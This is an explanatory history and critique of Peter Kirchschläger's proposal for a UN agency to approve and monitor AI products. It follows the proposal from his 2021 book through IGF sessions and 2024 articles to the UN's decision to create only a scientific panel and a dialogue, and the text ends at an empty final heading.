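# Peter G. Kirchschläger's campaign for a UN agency for AI, the International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA)

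## What Kirchschläger proposes, and how he first presented it (2021–2022)

The International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) is a proposed United Nations body that would monitor artificial intelligence (AI) and decide which AI products may go on sale. Peter G. Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland, proposed it in 2021 and has since campaigned for it in journal papers and newspaper articles, at a UN forum, and with a list of prominent supporters. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for military use.

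Kirchschläger, whose English publications spell the name Kirchschlaeger, is a theologian and philosopher who works on the ethics of technology and of human rights. He has held the chair of theological ethics at the University of Lucerne and directed its Institute of Social Ethics since 2017, according to the university's profile page, *Prof. Dr. theol. lic. phil. Peter G. Kirchschläger*. Since 2023 he has also been a guest professor at ETH Zurich and its AI Center. In August 2026 Pope Leo XIV made him an adviser to the Vatican's development department for five years, as the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress reported in *Papst beruft Ethiker Kirchschläger in Entwicklungsbehörde* (2026).

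### The book of 2021

Kirchschläger was already writing about the subject as a visiting fellow at Yale University between 2015 and 2017. In 2016 he published an essay on the digitalisation and robotisation of society, and in 2017 he published articles that discussed robots and criticised the idea of "moral technologies". By 2019 he was in Lucerne and was treating digital transformation as a human rights issue.

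The agency appears in Kirchschläger's *Digital Transformation and Ethics* (2021), a 537-page survey of topics ranging from health care and cryptocurrencies to automated weapons. The closing chapter, on how to create a future ethically, has about three pages on an "International Data-Based Systems Agency DSA" (the abbreviation IDA came later), alongside sections on basic income, taxes and patents.

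The book opens with fifteen pages of praise from more than fifty people, including Cardinal Peter Turkson, then head of the Vatican department that Kirchschläger now advises; the economist Jeffrey Sachs, an adviser to the UN Secretary-General; and the artist Ai Weiwei. Michael Kirby, a former judge of the High Court of Australia, is the only contributor who mentions the agency, and he also notes the 30 principles that would govern its work. Sachs writes that humanity must put human rights at the core of governing digital technologies, which supports Kirchschläger's approach but does not imply support for a new UN agency.

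### "Data-based systems" and human rights

Kirchschläger writes "data-based systems" (DS) instead of "artificial intelligence". In *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of "AI"*, Kirchschläger (2025) argues that intelligence lies in how someone goes about a task as well as in solving it, and that machines imitate only some cognitive abilities. Engineers can train a care robot to cry when the patient cries, but they could also train it to slap the patient, and it would do either equally well. A self-driving car might set itself the rule of arriving as fast as possible, but it could not recognise that harming people on the way is wrong. He concludes that machines cannot be moral agents and that humans are fully responsible for them.

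The name he prefers, "data-based systems", describes what he thinks the technology does, which is to collect and evaluate data and base perceptions, predictions and decisions on them. It also draws attention to weaknesses such as biased data, confusion of correlation with cause, and results that nobody can explain. In the same article he writes that AI is getting "dumber and dumber" because it feeds more and more on its own output. AI systems have since become more capable, which contradicts this claim, but the case for an agency does not depend on it.

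The term "data-based systems" covers much that few people would call AI, so an agency for such systems would have a much wider scope than an agency for AI models. In 2021 one of Kirchschläger's examples was video-conference software, and in 2025 social media was prominent among the dangers he listed.

Kirchschläger calls the standard that all this technology should meet "human rights-based data-based systems" (HRBDS). Under this standard, those who design, develop, produce, distribute or use a system must respect human rights at every stage, and must do without any system that conflicts with them. He chooses human rights because they are a minimum. They protect survival and a life in dignity, they belong to no single culture or religion, and in his view they leave room for invention where a more demanding ethic might stifle it. He considers AI that classifies tumours more precisely a real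 gain, but holds that no such gain can make up for a violation of someone's rights.

### What the agency would do

Kirchschläger calls most existing rules for AI "the sermons", meaning declarations, principles and guidelines that nobody has to follow. He calls national and regional laws "the locals", because they apply only within borders that the technology crosses. In his view, neither kind can stop violations of human rights, and neither forces technology companies to change their business practices or makes states and companies accountable. That is too sweeping for the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and provides for fines, although it applies only to the European market.

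IDA would have three functions:

- **Market approval.** A product would need permission before anyone may sell it, as medicines do.
- **Monitoring and enforcement.** The agency would watch for violations of human rights with or by data-based systems, and act against them.
- **Technical cooperation.** It would help countries work together so that humanity realises the benefits of the technology sooner.

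The legal basis would be a UN resolution adopting a statute for the agency. States and non-state actors, including technology companies, could join by ratifying the statute. Kirchschläger's detailed plan, *The 30 IDA-Principles* (2024), provides for a director general and a board, both elected by the UN General Assembly, as well as enforcement committees and a team of inspectors.

The principles range from general to drastic. They require systems to be explainable and predictable, and they forbid lethal automated weapons and "super-data-based systems", which Kirchschläger links to the "singularity", the supposed point at which machines surpass human abilities. Some of the principles would be hard to apply. Kirchschläger himself counts unpredictable and inexplicable results among the main faults of present systems, and the 28th principle makes all thirty indivisible, so an authority that took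 the list literally would have to refuse many products now in use.

The plan is also unclear about who would grant approval. The 15th principle gives the task to national authorities, modelled on food and drug regulators, but the plan also lists deciding on market access among IDA's powers. Kirchschläger's *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* (2024) describes the agency as a partner and supporter of the national authorities, which leaves open whose decision would count if the two disagreed.

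### The example of an app

In the 2025 article, Kirchschläger gives the example of an app that sexualises images of children. He writes that a company can put such an app on the market today, and that the only consequence for the company is earning a lot of money. This overstates the lack of legal consequences, since many countries punish people who make or spread sexual images of children. But those laws mostly take effect after the harm. In most places no public authority has to examine an app before it goes on sale, and he wants to close this gap.

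Under IDA, the company would have to submit a digital application for its research and development project before starting work. An AI system would assess the application against the 30 principles and the legal requirements, and humans would make the final decision. A project to sexualise pictures of children would fail on the first principle, respect for human rights. If the company went ahead under a different description, the agency could still examine the design and development work.

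Once the app was finished, the company would also need market approval to sell it. Kirchschläger expects this requirement to affect development too, because a company will not develop a product it knows cannot pass.

Suppose the app reached the public all the same. IDA could require reports and operating records, and its inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data". It could also search for such apps with AI. If software can identify malignant tumour cells on a screen, Kirchschläger reasons, it must also be able to identify racist or sexist apps. The agency would then ask the company to put matters right within a reasonable time. If the company failed to do so, IDA could

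- call for the app's disconnection and deactivation,
- impose a fine, calculated as a percentage of the company's profit before tax,
- suspend the company's rights as a member, and
- report the case to the UN's member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

Kirchschläger holds that a shutdown is always feasible because every data-based system needs electricity and a flow of data, and someone can cut off either. He also argues that every system leaves data traces that make it possible to identify those responsible. The shutdown argument is sound for an app that runs on its maker's servers but weaker for software that people have already copied to their own machines.

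The application stage would also be difficult, because few companies would declare such a purpose. The app would more probably be submitted as a harmless tool for making portraits, and its makers might not know what it does with a photograph of a child. Examiners would have to test what the product generates as well as read the company's papers. The 13th principle calls for regular evaluation of every system but does not specify how to do it. The plan also does not explain how the agency would bind a company that never ratified the statute and has no membership rights to lose.

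### Why the nuclear agency is the model

The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects their facilities for signs of military use. Kirchschläger calls it a UN agency with "teeth". He thinks AI, like nuclear technology, can do great good and great damage. He argues that humanity developed and used the atomic bomb, then restricted the technology despite strong resistance. He mainly credits international rules, their enforcement and the IAEA with preventing worse damage.

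He considered two other UN bodies as models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplies governments with scientific findings, but it has no legal authority and no means of enforcement, so he expects a similar panel on AI to change little. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air traffic and audits compliance, but he doubts whether aviation, a self-contained industry, can be compared with a technology used in every industry. Others could raise the same objection to his own comparison of AI with nuclear power.

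### The session at the Internet Governance Forum, December 2021

Kirchschläger took the proposal to the UN in the same year the book appeared. In December 2021, his institute organised a session to present HRBDS at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss the internet without taking binding decisions. The three speakers, Kirchschläger, the postdoctoral researcher Evelyne Tauchnitz and the doctoral student Aaron Butler, all belonged to the institute. The IGF's page *Human Rights-Based Data-Based Systems* (2021) shows that the agency, then abbreviated DSA, was part of the programme from the start. The organisers presented it as a result of the HRBDS concept, reasoning that if human rights are to bind the makers of technology, some institution has to ensure that they do.

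The session's description uses privacy to illustrate the concept. In it, Kirchschläger argues that people should not be able to sell their personal data, because privacy is linked to human dignity. He asks whether anyone would sell a love letter or a family dinner conversation to the state or a corporation. He also calls for profitable video-conference software that does not expose its users to surveillance.

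Kirchschläger offered two precedents for the agency besides the IAEA. The first was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer despite resistance from industry. The hole in the layer is slowly closing. The second was American aviation, where strict regulation allowed the industry to flourish. He took the aviation example from Dorian Selz, a software entrepreneur who had used it at a workshop in Zurich in 2019 and who also recommended the book. Both cases are evidence that strict rules can work and need not ruin an industry. They are weaker evidence for a single world authority over a general technology, because the Montreal Protocol covered a defined group of chemicals and the aviation rules were national.

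The agency Kirchschläger proposed in 2021 would supervise and monitor, host scientific and technical cooperation, and help create and enforce stricter laws. Neither the session description nor the session report mentions market approval, the function he listed first in 2025.

One member of the online audience asked how to secure human rights as the standard. The speakers replied that enforcement should not be left to private companies alone, and proposed a strategy on several levels of government in dialogue with the companies. Another asked how the agency would relate to existing bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which writes technical standards. The speakers answered that it would be an umbrella organisation that coordinates regional enforcement and helps to turn human rights from a recommendation into binding law. The replies, as recorded in the Internet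 Governance Forum's report, do not settle who could punish a company or what would happen if the agency and an existing body disagreed. The 2024 plan includes inspectors, fines and the power to call for a shutdown.

Kirchschläger's *Ethische KI?* (2022), published in a journal for German-speaking specialists in business computing, discusses what he calls data-based systems and the ethical grounds for giving up those that violate human rights or destroy the environment. He returned to the forum with his proposal for the agency in 2023.

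## 2023: a wider debate and a session at the UN's internet forum

Kirchschläger proposed his agency in 2021, before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months of the release, people far outside the field were discussing how to control AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful future systems would probably need something like the IAEA. The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, called for international oversight at about the same time.

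Kirchschläger restated his case in *An AI future worthy of humanity*, an article on ETH Zurich's Zukunftsblog ("future blog"). The article probably dates from June or July 2023, since he writes that he made his proposal two years earlier, and a text of 17 July shares one of its sentences almost word for word.

Most of the article is about why AI needs international rules. Assistance systems can help people with disabilities live more independently, he writes, but they can also violate privacy and, with enough data about a person, manipulate them. He compares this to knowing which piano keys to press for the desired tune, be it a purchase or a vote. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and he welcomed the draft because it put people's rights ahead of the business interests of a few companies. He also wanted it to protect refugees and make it easier to complain about damage.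 His view of regional law here is friendlier than his remarks about "the locals" suggest, although he still held that a global matter needs a global approach.

In the article, he describes IDA as a "global supervisory and approvals agency". By then his public case for the agency included market approval, which had been absent from his 2021 session.

Kirchschläger also reports that The Elders "recently took up" his recommendations for human rights-based systems and a global agency to monitor them. He says only that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had referred to human rights-based systems and to a coordinated global response "towards an institutional solution". *An AI future worthy of humanity*, a notice on the website of his university, the University of Lucerne, describes both The Elders and Guterres as supporters of IDA itself. But support for an international AI body does not imply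 support for IDA. Agreement with Kirchschläger also does not show that the idea came from him, since OpenAI's leaders were making the same comparison with nuclear power that spring.

By July 2023 the campaign had reached Australia, where others were passing on Kirchschläger's proposal. *Artificial Intelligence creates a challenge for human rights*, dated 17 July 2023, is an unsigned appeal on the website of Sev Ozdowski, a former Australian human rights commissioner. It is an appeal for readers to register their support on a website that Kirchschläger had set up for IDA, and to tell their human rights networks and media contacts. Its description of the agency is Kirchschläger's own, nearly word for word, so it is not an independent assessment.

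### The session in Kyoto

The Internet Governance Forum met in Kyoto from 8 to 12 October 2023. On the afternoon of 9 October, Kirchschläger's institute held a one-hour session there, *Promoting Human Rights through an International Data Agency* (2023), which the programme lists as a "Launch / Award Event". Each panellist had less than five minutes to speak before questions from the room and the online audience.

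In 2021 all three speakers had come from the institute. This time Evelyne Tauchnitz, one of those three, moderated, and five researchers from elsewhere joined Kirchschläger on the panel:

- Kutoma Wakunuma of De Montfort University in Britain
- Frank Kirchner, a roboticist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence
- Hyeoung Joo Kim of Chung-Ang University in Seoul
- Migle Laukyte of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, a member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies
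- Yuri Lima of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro

The organisers had also promised experts from governments and the private sector, but no official or company representative spoke. All five guests supported the agency, and Laukyte greeted most of the others as people she already knew, so the panel was not a hard test of the idea.

Kirchschläger presented IDA as the result of a research project he had begun at Yale and completed in Lucerne. He first repeated his demand for human rights-based systems, which this time covered everything from the extraction of raw materials onward, and then turned to the agency and its model, the IAEA. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, which consists of uncorrected live captions, he said he was "fully aware" that the IAEA is "not the perfect solution" and has geopolitical implications, but that it had still managed to avoid the worst.

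He did not explain the imperfections. One is that the IAEA's inspectors can work only where a state lets them in. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon four years later. A government that wanted to protect its AI companies could likewise turn away IDA's inspectors.

### What the panellists wanted from the agency

Wakunuma's main concern was who would be "at the table". She said developers think about a technology's benefits from design to release but seldom about its consequences, while ownership and control stay in a few hands. This can lead to dependency and "digital colonialism" in poorer countries. She wanted people in those countries to help create the technology, and an agency that acts before harm appears. Kirchschläger's later plan partly meets this demand, because the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, would elect the agency's leaders.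 But the plan also lets technology companies join, and she was worried about their power.

Kim took the need for an agency as self-evident. South Korea had decided three months earlier to teach schoolchildren about AI from 2025 and to use AI tools in subjects such as mathematics and English, and he thought a technology spreading this fast needed a "control tower". He was more interested in how to build the agency. One difficulty he raised was that a body that supervises the use of data will itself gather a lot of data, so someone has to supervise that body too. He asked that the agency earn trust through transparency and fairness.

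His other difficulty was that human rights, in his view, remain abstract until people apply them in a particular culture, in Africa or Asia for example. He proposed that ethicists and philosophers from different regions work out together how the general values relate to the particular ones. The difficulty is fundamental because Kirchschläger chose human rights as his standard on the grounds that they belong to no single culture. An examiner deciding whether to approve a product needs to know what a right such as privacy requires in a given case, and societies disagree about that.

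No one answered either point during the session. The first has since become more pressing, because the 2024 plan would give inspectors unlimited access.

Laukyte made the most practical suggestion, that IDA collect assessments of how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights and make them available worldwide. Otherwise, she argued, a company barred from doing something in Europe would do it on another continent. The European Parliament wanted anyone introducing a high-risk system to carry out such an assessment first, a duty missing from the original draft of the AI Act. As she described it, the assessment would cover where and on whom the system would be used, what harm was foreseeable, and how to check that the system complied with the law. National authorities would receive the results. An agency could collect and share them without fines or inspectors, as long as governments agreed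 to hand over the documents. It would warn other countries of a danger but would not oblige them to act.

Lima, speaking from Rio, talked about the people whose work sustains the digital economy. He mentioned Kenyan moderators who label harmful content to train ChatGPT, miners in Congo, and Uber drivers in Brazil who produce data for the self-driving cars that may replace them. He also said that discarded devices end up in landfills in Thailand. Citing the right to just conditions of work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he asked for an agency that exposes unfairness, identifies good practice and recommends solutions. His proposal fits Kirchschläger's demand for human rights along the whole supply chain. It would also take IDA into the field of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, which nobody on the panel mentioned.

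Kirchner, who builds robots, said that ageing societies will need machines for packing, cleaning and other tasks that are trivial for people but very hard for robots. Such machines depend on advanced AI, he said, so refusing to develop it was not an option. He worried that only a few private companies can pay for the large models behind it, and that not even rich states invest comparable sums.

He hoped that IDA would support and monitor common standards for everything from a robot's mechanics and electronics to how it makes decisions. In the 1970s, he recalled, a handful of specialists flew around the world to program IBM computers, until better tools let almost anyone write programs. Standards could open up robotics and AI to more people in the same way. They would also make it possible to trace every component "from cradle to grave", showing, for example, who made a motor, where, from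 what material and with what carbon footprint.

Kirchner and Kirchschläger both called their proposed agency IDA, but they were asking for rather different agencies. The panel did not discuss the difference. Kirchner expected openness to make AI safer, because people who understand a technology can better prevent its abuse, and he wanted the law to punish the misuse of AI, not its creation. Kirchschläger wants an authority to examine a product before anyone may sell it. The two aims also conflict, because the more people can build AI systems, the more systems an agency has to examine and the harder it becomes to shut one down.

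### Questions from the audience

A doctoral student of public administration from Seoul asked whether IDA would follow the model of the IAEA or that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The student also asked whether the nuclear model suits AI and what powers the agency would have.

Kirchschläger agreed that the nuclear model needed adapting but said it could still serve as a guide. He said that after a period of "beautiful declarations" with little effect, businesses were carrying on as usual. He argued that IDA should therefore run an approval process like the one everybody accepts for medicines and be able to punish companies as well as states. The underlying motive, he said, was "protecting the weak from the powerful", and in AI the powerful were now multinational technology companies more than states.

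In effect he was asking for a combination of the IAEA and a drug regulator. National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. The power to keep a product off the market comes from drug regulation, which is also mostly national. A world body that approves products and fines companies would go beyond either precedent. In Kyoto he assigned the approval process to IDA itself, but his 2024 plan would leave unclear who runs it.

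Wakunuma added that the European Union, the United States, Brazil and African countries were likely to write different laws. IDA could sift through them and work towards something like one global standard, though she expected this to be difficult.

An online participant asked how to protect an "international database" from hackers, and cited SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, as an example of rules that work across borders. He seems to have understood "data-based" as "database", and no one corrected him. Kirchschläger prefers the name for its accuracy, but it can evidently mislead people who hear it for the first time.

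His reply dealt with cybersecurity in general. He said IDA should promote technical cooperation and that its rules would have to be legally binding, because recommendations cannot stop attacks. He was optimistic about a global consensus because the economic damage threatens both states and companies. That is a weak reason for optimism, since some governments carry out such attacks themselves. Kirchner took up the idea of a database and proposed an open one, like Wikipedia, which its users would protect because they benefit from it. He was complaining that the big companies keep building the same expensive models when Tauchnitz had to stop him because time was up.

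### From the session to the forum's messages

The Internet Governance Forum takes no binding decisions, but its sessions can contribute to the "messages" it publishes. According to the forum's *IGF 2023 Summary*, organisers submit the key points of their sessions, the secretariat drafts the messages from them, and the public can comment before the final version appears. *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* (2023), by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, called these messages the meeting's main outcome. The UN expected them to inform the talks on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that its member states were to adopt in 2024.

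The Lucerne institute wrote the official report on its own event. The report's two calls to action are Kirchschläger's two demands, human rights-based systems and IDA, in his usual wording. It omits Kim's question about who controls the agency, Laukyte's collection of assessments and Kirchner's standards. It also omits market approval, although Kirchschläger had argued for it at the session.

The messages on AI do not mention IDA or propose a new agency. They call for regulation, stronger oversight, respect for human rights and a move from principles to practice, all of which Kirchschläger could endorse. The closest message to his view, on cybersecurity, suggests that the UN do more to analyse standards for new technologies and host discussion of them, which could help create the right institutions for turning principles into binding rules. This would not make the UN itself a regulator.

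The session also competed for attention with 354 others, at a meeting with more than 11,000 registered participants. Digital Watch, a news service on internet policy, does not mention it in its summary of that day's debates, *IGF2023 Daily #2* (2023). On AI, the summary highlights the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, which had agreed in September to develop an international code of conduct. Kirchschläger would count such a code among "the sermons". Digital Watch also complained that speakers kept repeating familiar points, such as the need to manage both the opportunities and the risks of digital technology, which is the first key point in the institute's report.

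The session gave Kirchschläger a public record on a UN website and the support of five scholars from outside his institute. He needed a larger audience to win over governments, and he continued to look for one in the press. On 3 December 2023 he called for IDA again in a guest article for the Swiss Sunday newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*. His university announced the article under the title *They are data-based systems, not artificial intelligence!* (2023).

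## 2024: newspaper articles, and what the UN decided instead

In 2024 the UN had two opportunities to consider creating an AI agency. Member states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, and the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of experts Guterres had convened in October 2023, was preparing recommendations on governing AI. Kirchschläger argued for IDA that year in newspapers, a journal and a policy brief.

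### The argument of *AI needs UN oversight*

Kirchschläger's main article of the year, *AI needs UN oversight*, appeared on 24 April 2024 with Project Syndicate, which supplies commentaries to newspapers around the world. It begins with two warnings from 2017 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. Elon Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking feared that it could be the worst event in the history of civilisation. Kirchschläger concludes that the world needs international guardrails so that AI serves the common good, by which he means that human rights hold everywhere, including online.

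He then makes his two usual demands, for human rights-based systems and for IDA, which would have authority to "help determine market approval for AI products". This is a weaker role than the one he proposed in Kyoto, where he wanted IDA to run the approval process itself.

He then repeats his argument that the IAEA made it possible to curtail nuclear development after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is the weakest step in the article, because nuclear development sped up after 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs before the IAEA began work in 1957, and their arsenals kept growing for decades. The agency has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, but that is a much narrower achievement.

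Kirchschläger names supporters, including The Elders and Pope Francis, and then cites two UN decisions. In July 2023 the Human Rights Council unanimously called for impact assessments, human oversight and legal accountability for new digital technologies. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Kirchschläger calls this resolution a landmark because member states recognised in it that people's rights need the same protection online as offline, throughout the life cycle of AI systems. He argues that the UN must now act on this global consensus by establishing IDA, which he calls the "obvious" next step.

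The resolution is not binding, which makes it one of "the sermons" in Kirchschläger's classification and helps to explain why every state could accept it. A government can agree that AI should respect human rights and still refuse to admit inspectors, so accepting the resolution does not imply support for IDA.

The resolution also contains a passage that would have supported his case better than the one he quotes. It asks states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, as the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital pointed out in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024). This is close to Kirchschläger's demand that people do without such systems. Global Partners Digital wanted the Compact to go further and name the uses in question, such as social scoring and software that infers people's emotions from their bodies. An approval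 authority could apply such a list far more easily than a general commitment to human rights.

### How far the articles travelled

The University of Lucerne's *Project Syndicate Articles Reprints Worldwide* lists reprints of the article by media in Uganda, Nepal, Kuwait and Mexico. Kirchschläger (2024) appeared in Brazil on 23 May, in a Portuguese translation of the Mexican version. This is a wide spread for an academic's proposal, but none of the reprints on the university's list appeared in the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Nor do reprints show that any government was interested.

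On 2 May, the Berlin daily *Der Tagesspiegel* printed a guest article by Kirchschläger titled "Nuclear technology as a role model: artificial intelligence must be tamed!" The University of Lucerne's notice *TAGESSPIEGEL* summarises it as a call for a global supervisory authority like the IAEA and does not mention market approval. Kirchschläger had also presented IDA in April on the German-language podcast *Durchblick*, where he spoke about technology companies' efforts to prevent regulation.

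He also wrote a commentary for specialists, *Securing a peaceful, sustainable, and humane future* (Kirchschlaeger, 2024), in *Data & Policy*, a Cambridge University Press journal. The journal received it five days after the Project Syndicate article came out and accepted it on 5 June. In it he adds an argument aimed at business. He argues that a single global agency would make rules less fragmented between countries, and that precise, strictly enforced regulation can bring economic advantages. He offers no figures for this. Companies would gain from a world authority mainly if its approval replaced national approvals, but he plans for IDA to work alongside national regulators, so a company might have to satisfy both.

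### A policy brief for the G20

Kirchschläger and Shamira Ahmed of the Data Economy Policy Hub, a research organisation, addressed their policy brief to the G20, the group of large economies. They wrote it for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency in 2024. The brief pays more attention to poorer countries than Kirchschläger's own articles do. Ahmed and Kirchschläger warn that a patchwork of national rules will probably hurt low- and middle-income countries. They want more technical cooperation among developing countries, and tests of how well language models handle languages for which little data exists.

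They ask the G20 to support creating IDA at the UN and suggest pooling money for it from regional banks, philanthropists and aid donors. They also sketch three futures. If nothing is done, "DS Governs Humans". If the new agency is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), "Humans Talk – DS Act Differently". Humans govern the technology only if IDA is created. The brief gives no evidence that these are the likely outcomes, and it omits an obvious fourth possibility, that governments create IDA but the states with the largest AI companies don't join.

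### Objections to the nuclear comparison

All these texts rely on an analogy between AI and nuclear technology that several specialists reject. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the British institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the analogy distorts the debate about regulation.

A practical difficulty is deciding what AI inspectors would measure. Nuclear inspectors' work centres on "significant quantities" of material: 8 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Peace Research Center Prague (2024) considered whether computing power could serve the same purpose for AI and concluded that the threshold would always be changing, because better algorithms change how much a developer can do with a given amount of computing power. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *Why the IAEA model may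 not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, adds that nuclear safeguards follow known materials and facilities, while the ways AI could cause a catastrophe are less clear.

AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear technology. Enriching uranium takes large industrial plants, but a trained AI model is a file that others can copy at almost no cost once someone has published it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the nuclear analogy raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models.

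The wide use of AI creates a further problem for market approval, which the IAEA does not handle. The US Food and Drug Administration approves about fifty new medicines a year. Developers release thousands of new apps, many of which now contain AI. Under Kirchschläger's plan, a human would have to make the final decision on each one.

He and Ahmed concede part of this in the brief for T20 Brasil. They accept that nuclear technology involves physical assets, while AI changes quickly and consists of data and algorithms on a borderless internet. They reply that these same characteristics "allow IDA to monitor DS and to intervene if necessary", but do not explain how IDA would do this for a file on thousands of private computers.

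The brief also says that the IAEA has limited enforcement mechanisms, struggles with fast-changing technology, and relies on inspections that are expensive and open to manipulation. For IDA it proposes stronger binding agreements, more flexible rules, advanced monitoring and approval before sale. These are sensible aims, but admitting that the IAEA's enforcement is limited damages the rest of the campaign, because the agency's "teeth" are Kirchschläger's main reason for choosing it as the model. In his newspaper article of the same year, he praised its "strong enforcement mechanisms".

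The brief lists data management, safety, regulation, cybersecurity, and legal and ethical questions as common to the two technologies, but banks and hospitals deal with all of these too.

Kirchschläger also replies that humanity has restrained itself before, with nuclear technology and with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. This is a fair answer to people who think governments will never agree on limits, but it does not explain what an AI inspector would inspect.

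A better defence is that training the largest AI models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, so an agency could count and inspect them. But that agency would supervise only a few powerful developers. It would miss an app that sexualises pictures of children, Kirchschläger's leading example, because such an app does not need a giant data centre.

### Commenting on the UN and taking part

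Both the Compact's organisers and the Advisory Body accepted written submissions, but a search found none by Kirchschläger or his institute.

The UN's *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists well over a hundred papers, the latest from April 2023. They came from governments, Google, Amnesty International, Ahmed's Data Economy Policy Hub and a few individual academics. The titles do not mention Kirchschläger, the Lucerne institute or IDA. The list leaves out answers sent through the online form and comments on the 2024 drafts, so he may have contributed in another way. He was not a member of the Advisory Body. It received more than 250 written submissions, including some from 100 individuals, but its final report does not name them.

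The session in Kyoto is the closest thing to a documented contribution, but the messages that the forum passed on to the Compact's negotiators did not include the agency.

### What the Advisory Body said about an agency

Kirchschläger wanted a new international agency for AI, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had explicit permission to recommend one. Its terms of reference allowed it to propose the agency's functions, form and timetable in its second report. In that report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published on 19 September, the body wrote, "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency".

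The experts gave two reasons. They said their consultations had shown that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Kirchschläger had been arguing for such an agency for three years, so the first reason implies that arguments like his were not convincing, whether or not the experts had read his.

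They shared much of his diagnosis. They found a "global governance deficit", complained that accountability was often absent and compliance often depended on goodwill, and noted that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. But their seven recommendations were much more modest than his: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

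The Advisory Body also said that an agency might become necessary if there were signs of "superintelligence" or the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or trace back to a person, company or state. The agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations, and monitor systems that threaten peace or could cause grave breaches of human rights. Much of this matches Kirchschläger's plan, but the list does not include market approval or fines for companies.

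The Advisory Body and Kirchschläger disagree mainly about what would justify an agency. The Advisory Body would consider one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Kirchschläger thinks existing human rights violations are reason enough. The Advisory Body itself warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, and it relied on the panel and the dialogue for early warning. One member, the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, told Silicon Republic in *UN AI body* that plans for an agency with enforcement powers "should continue to be discussed".

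The Advisory Body sided with the critics on the nuclear comparison. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, much of it under state control, while AI is spread across industries and countries. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the experts expected AI weapons to be neither. They also described how states accept IAEA safeguards in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. IDA would have less to offer, because companies already sell AI worldwide and give some of it away.

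### What the Global Digital Compact created

Three days later, on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the Compact, the member states decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (as recalled in a later draft resolution, UN 2025), but they did not create an agency.

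Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, as is also clear from the draft. The UN thus left out military uses, the area in which the agency Kirchschläger takes as his model does its best-known work.

The panel closely resembles the IPCC, which the Advisory Body had named as a precedent. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus now the real work begins*, forty experts will publish an annual assessment of existing research and send it to the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue. The panel is therefore smaller and faster than the IPCC, which takes several years over each full assessment, but it has no more power to enforce anything.

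| Body | Main work | Consequence for those who do not comply |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Summarises climate research for governments | None |
| ICAO | Sets aviation standards and audits compliance | States can restrict access to their markets |
| IAEA | Shares civilian nuclear technology and inspects for military use | The agency reports the state, and the UN Security Council may act |
| Scientific panel on AI | Summarises AI research every year | None |
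| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and others together to talk | None |
| IDA (proposed) | Would approve and monitor AI products and promote cooperation | Fines, and calls for deactivation |

Kirchschläger had rejected the IPCC as a model because it has no legal authority. The Advisory Body's experts valued it because they thought governments rarely agree on a policy until they agree on the facts, and they credited it with steering the UN's climate conferences towards concrete results. To show the model's weakness, Kirchschläger quotes Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who warned that the world had waited too long on climate change. But in the same passage, Türk sees the UN's central role as bringing the parties together and advising on progress, which fits the panel and the dialogue better than IDA.

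The UN did not adopt the ICAO model either, since neither of the new bodies can set binding standards or audit anyone. Of the three existing agencies in the table, ICAO comes closest to the function Kirchschläger now puts first, although he had dismissed it because aviation is a self-contained industry. The Advisory Body also called it an imperfect analogy. States enforce ICAO's safety standards by restricting market access, so an aircraft from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. An AI agency modeled on ICAO would write the standards and leave national authorities to keep unsafe products out. That would also settle who grants approval, which Kirchschläger's plan leaves unclear.

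### "Small steps"

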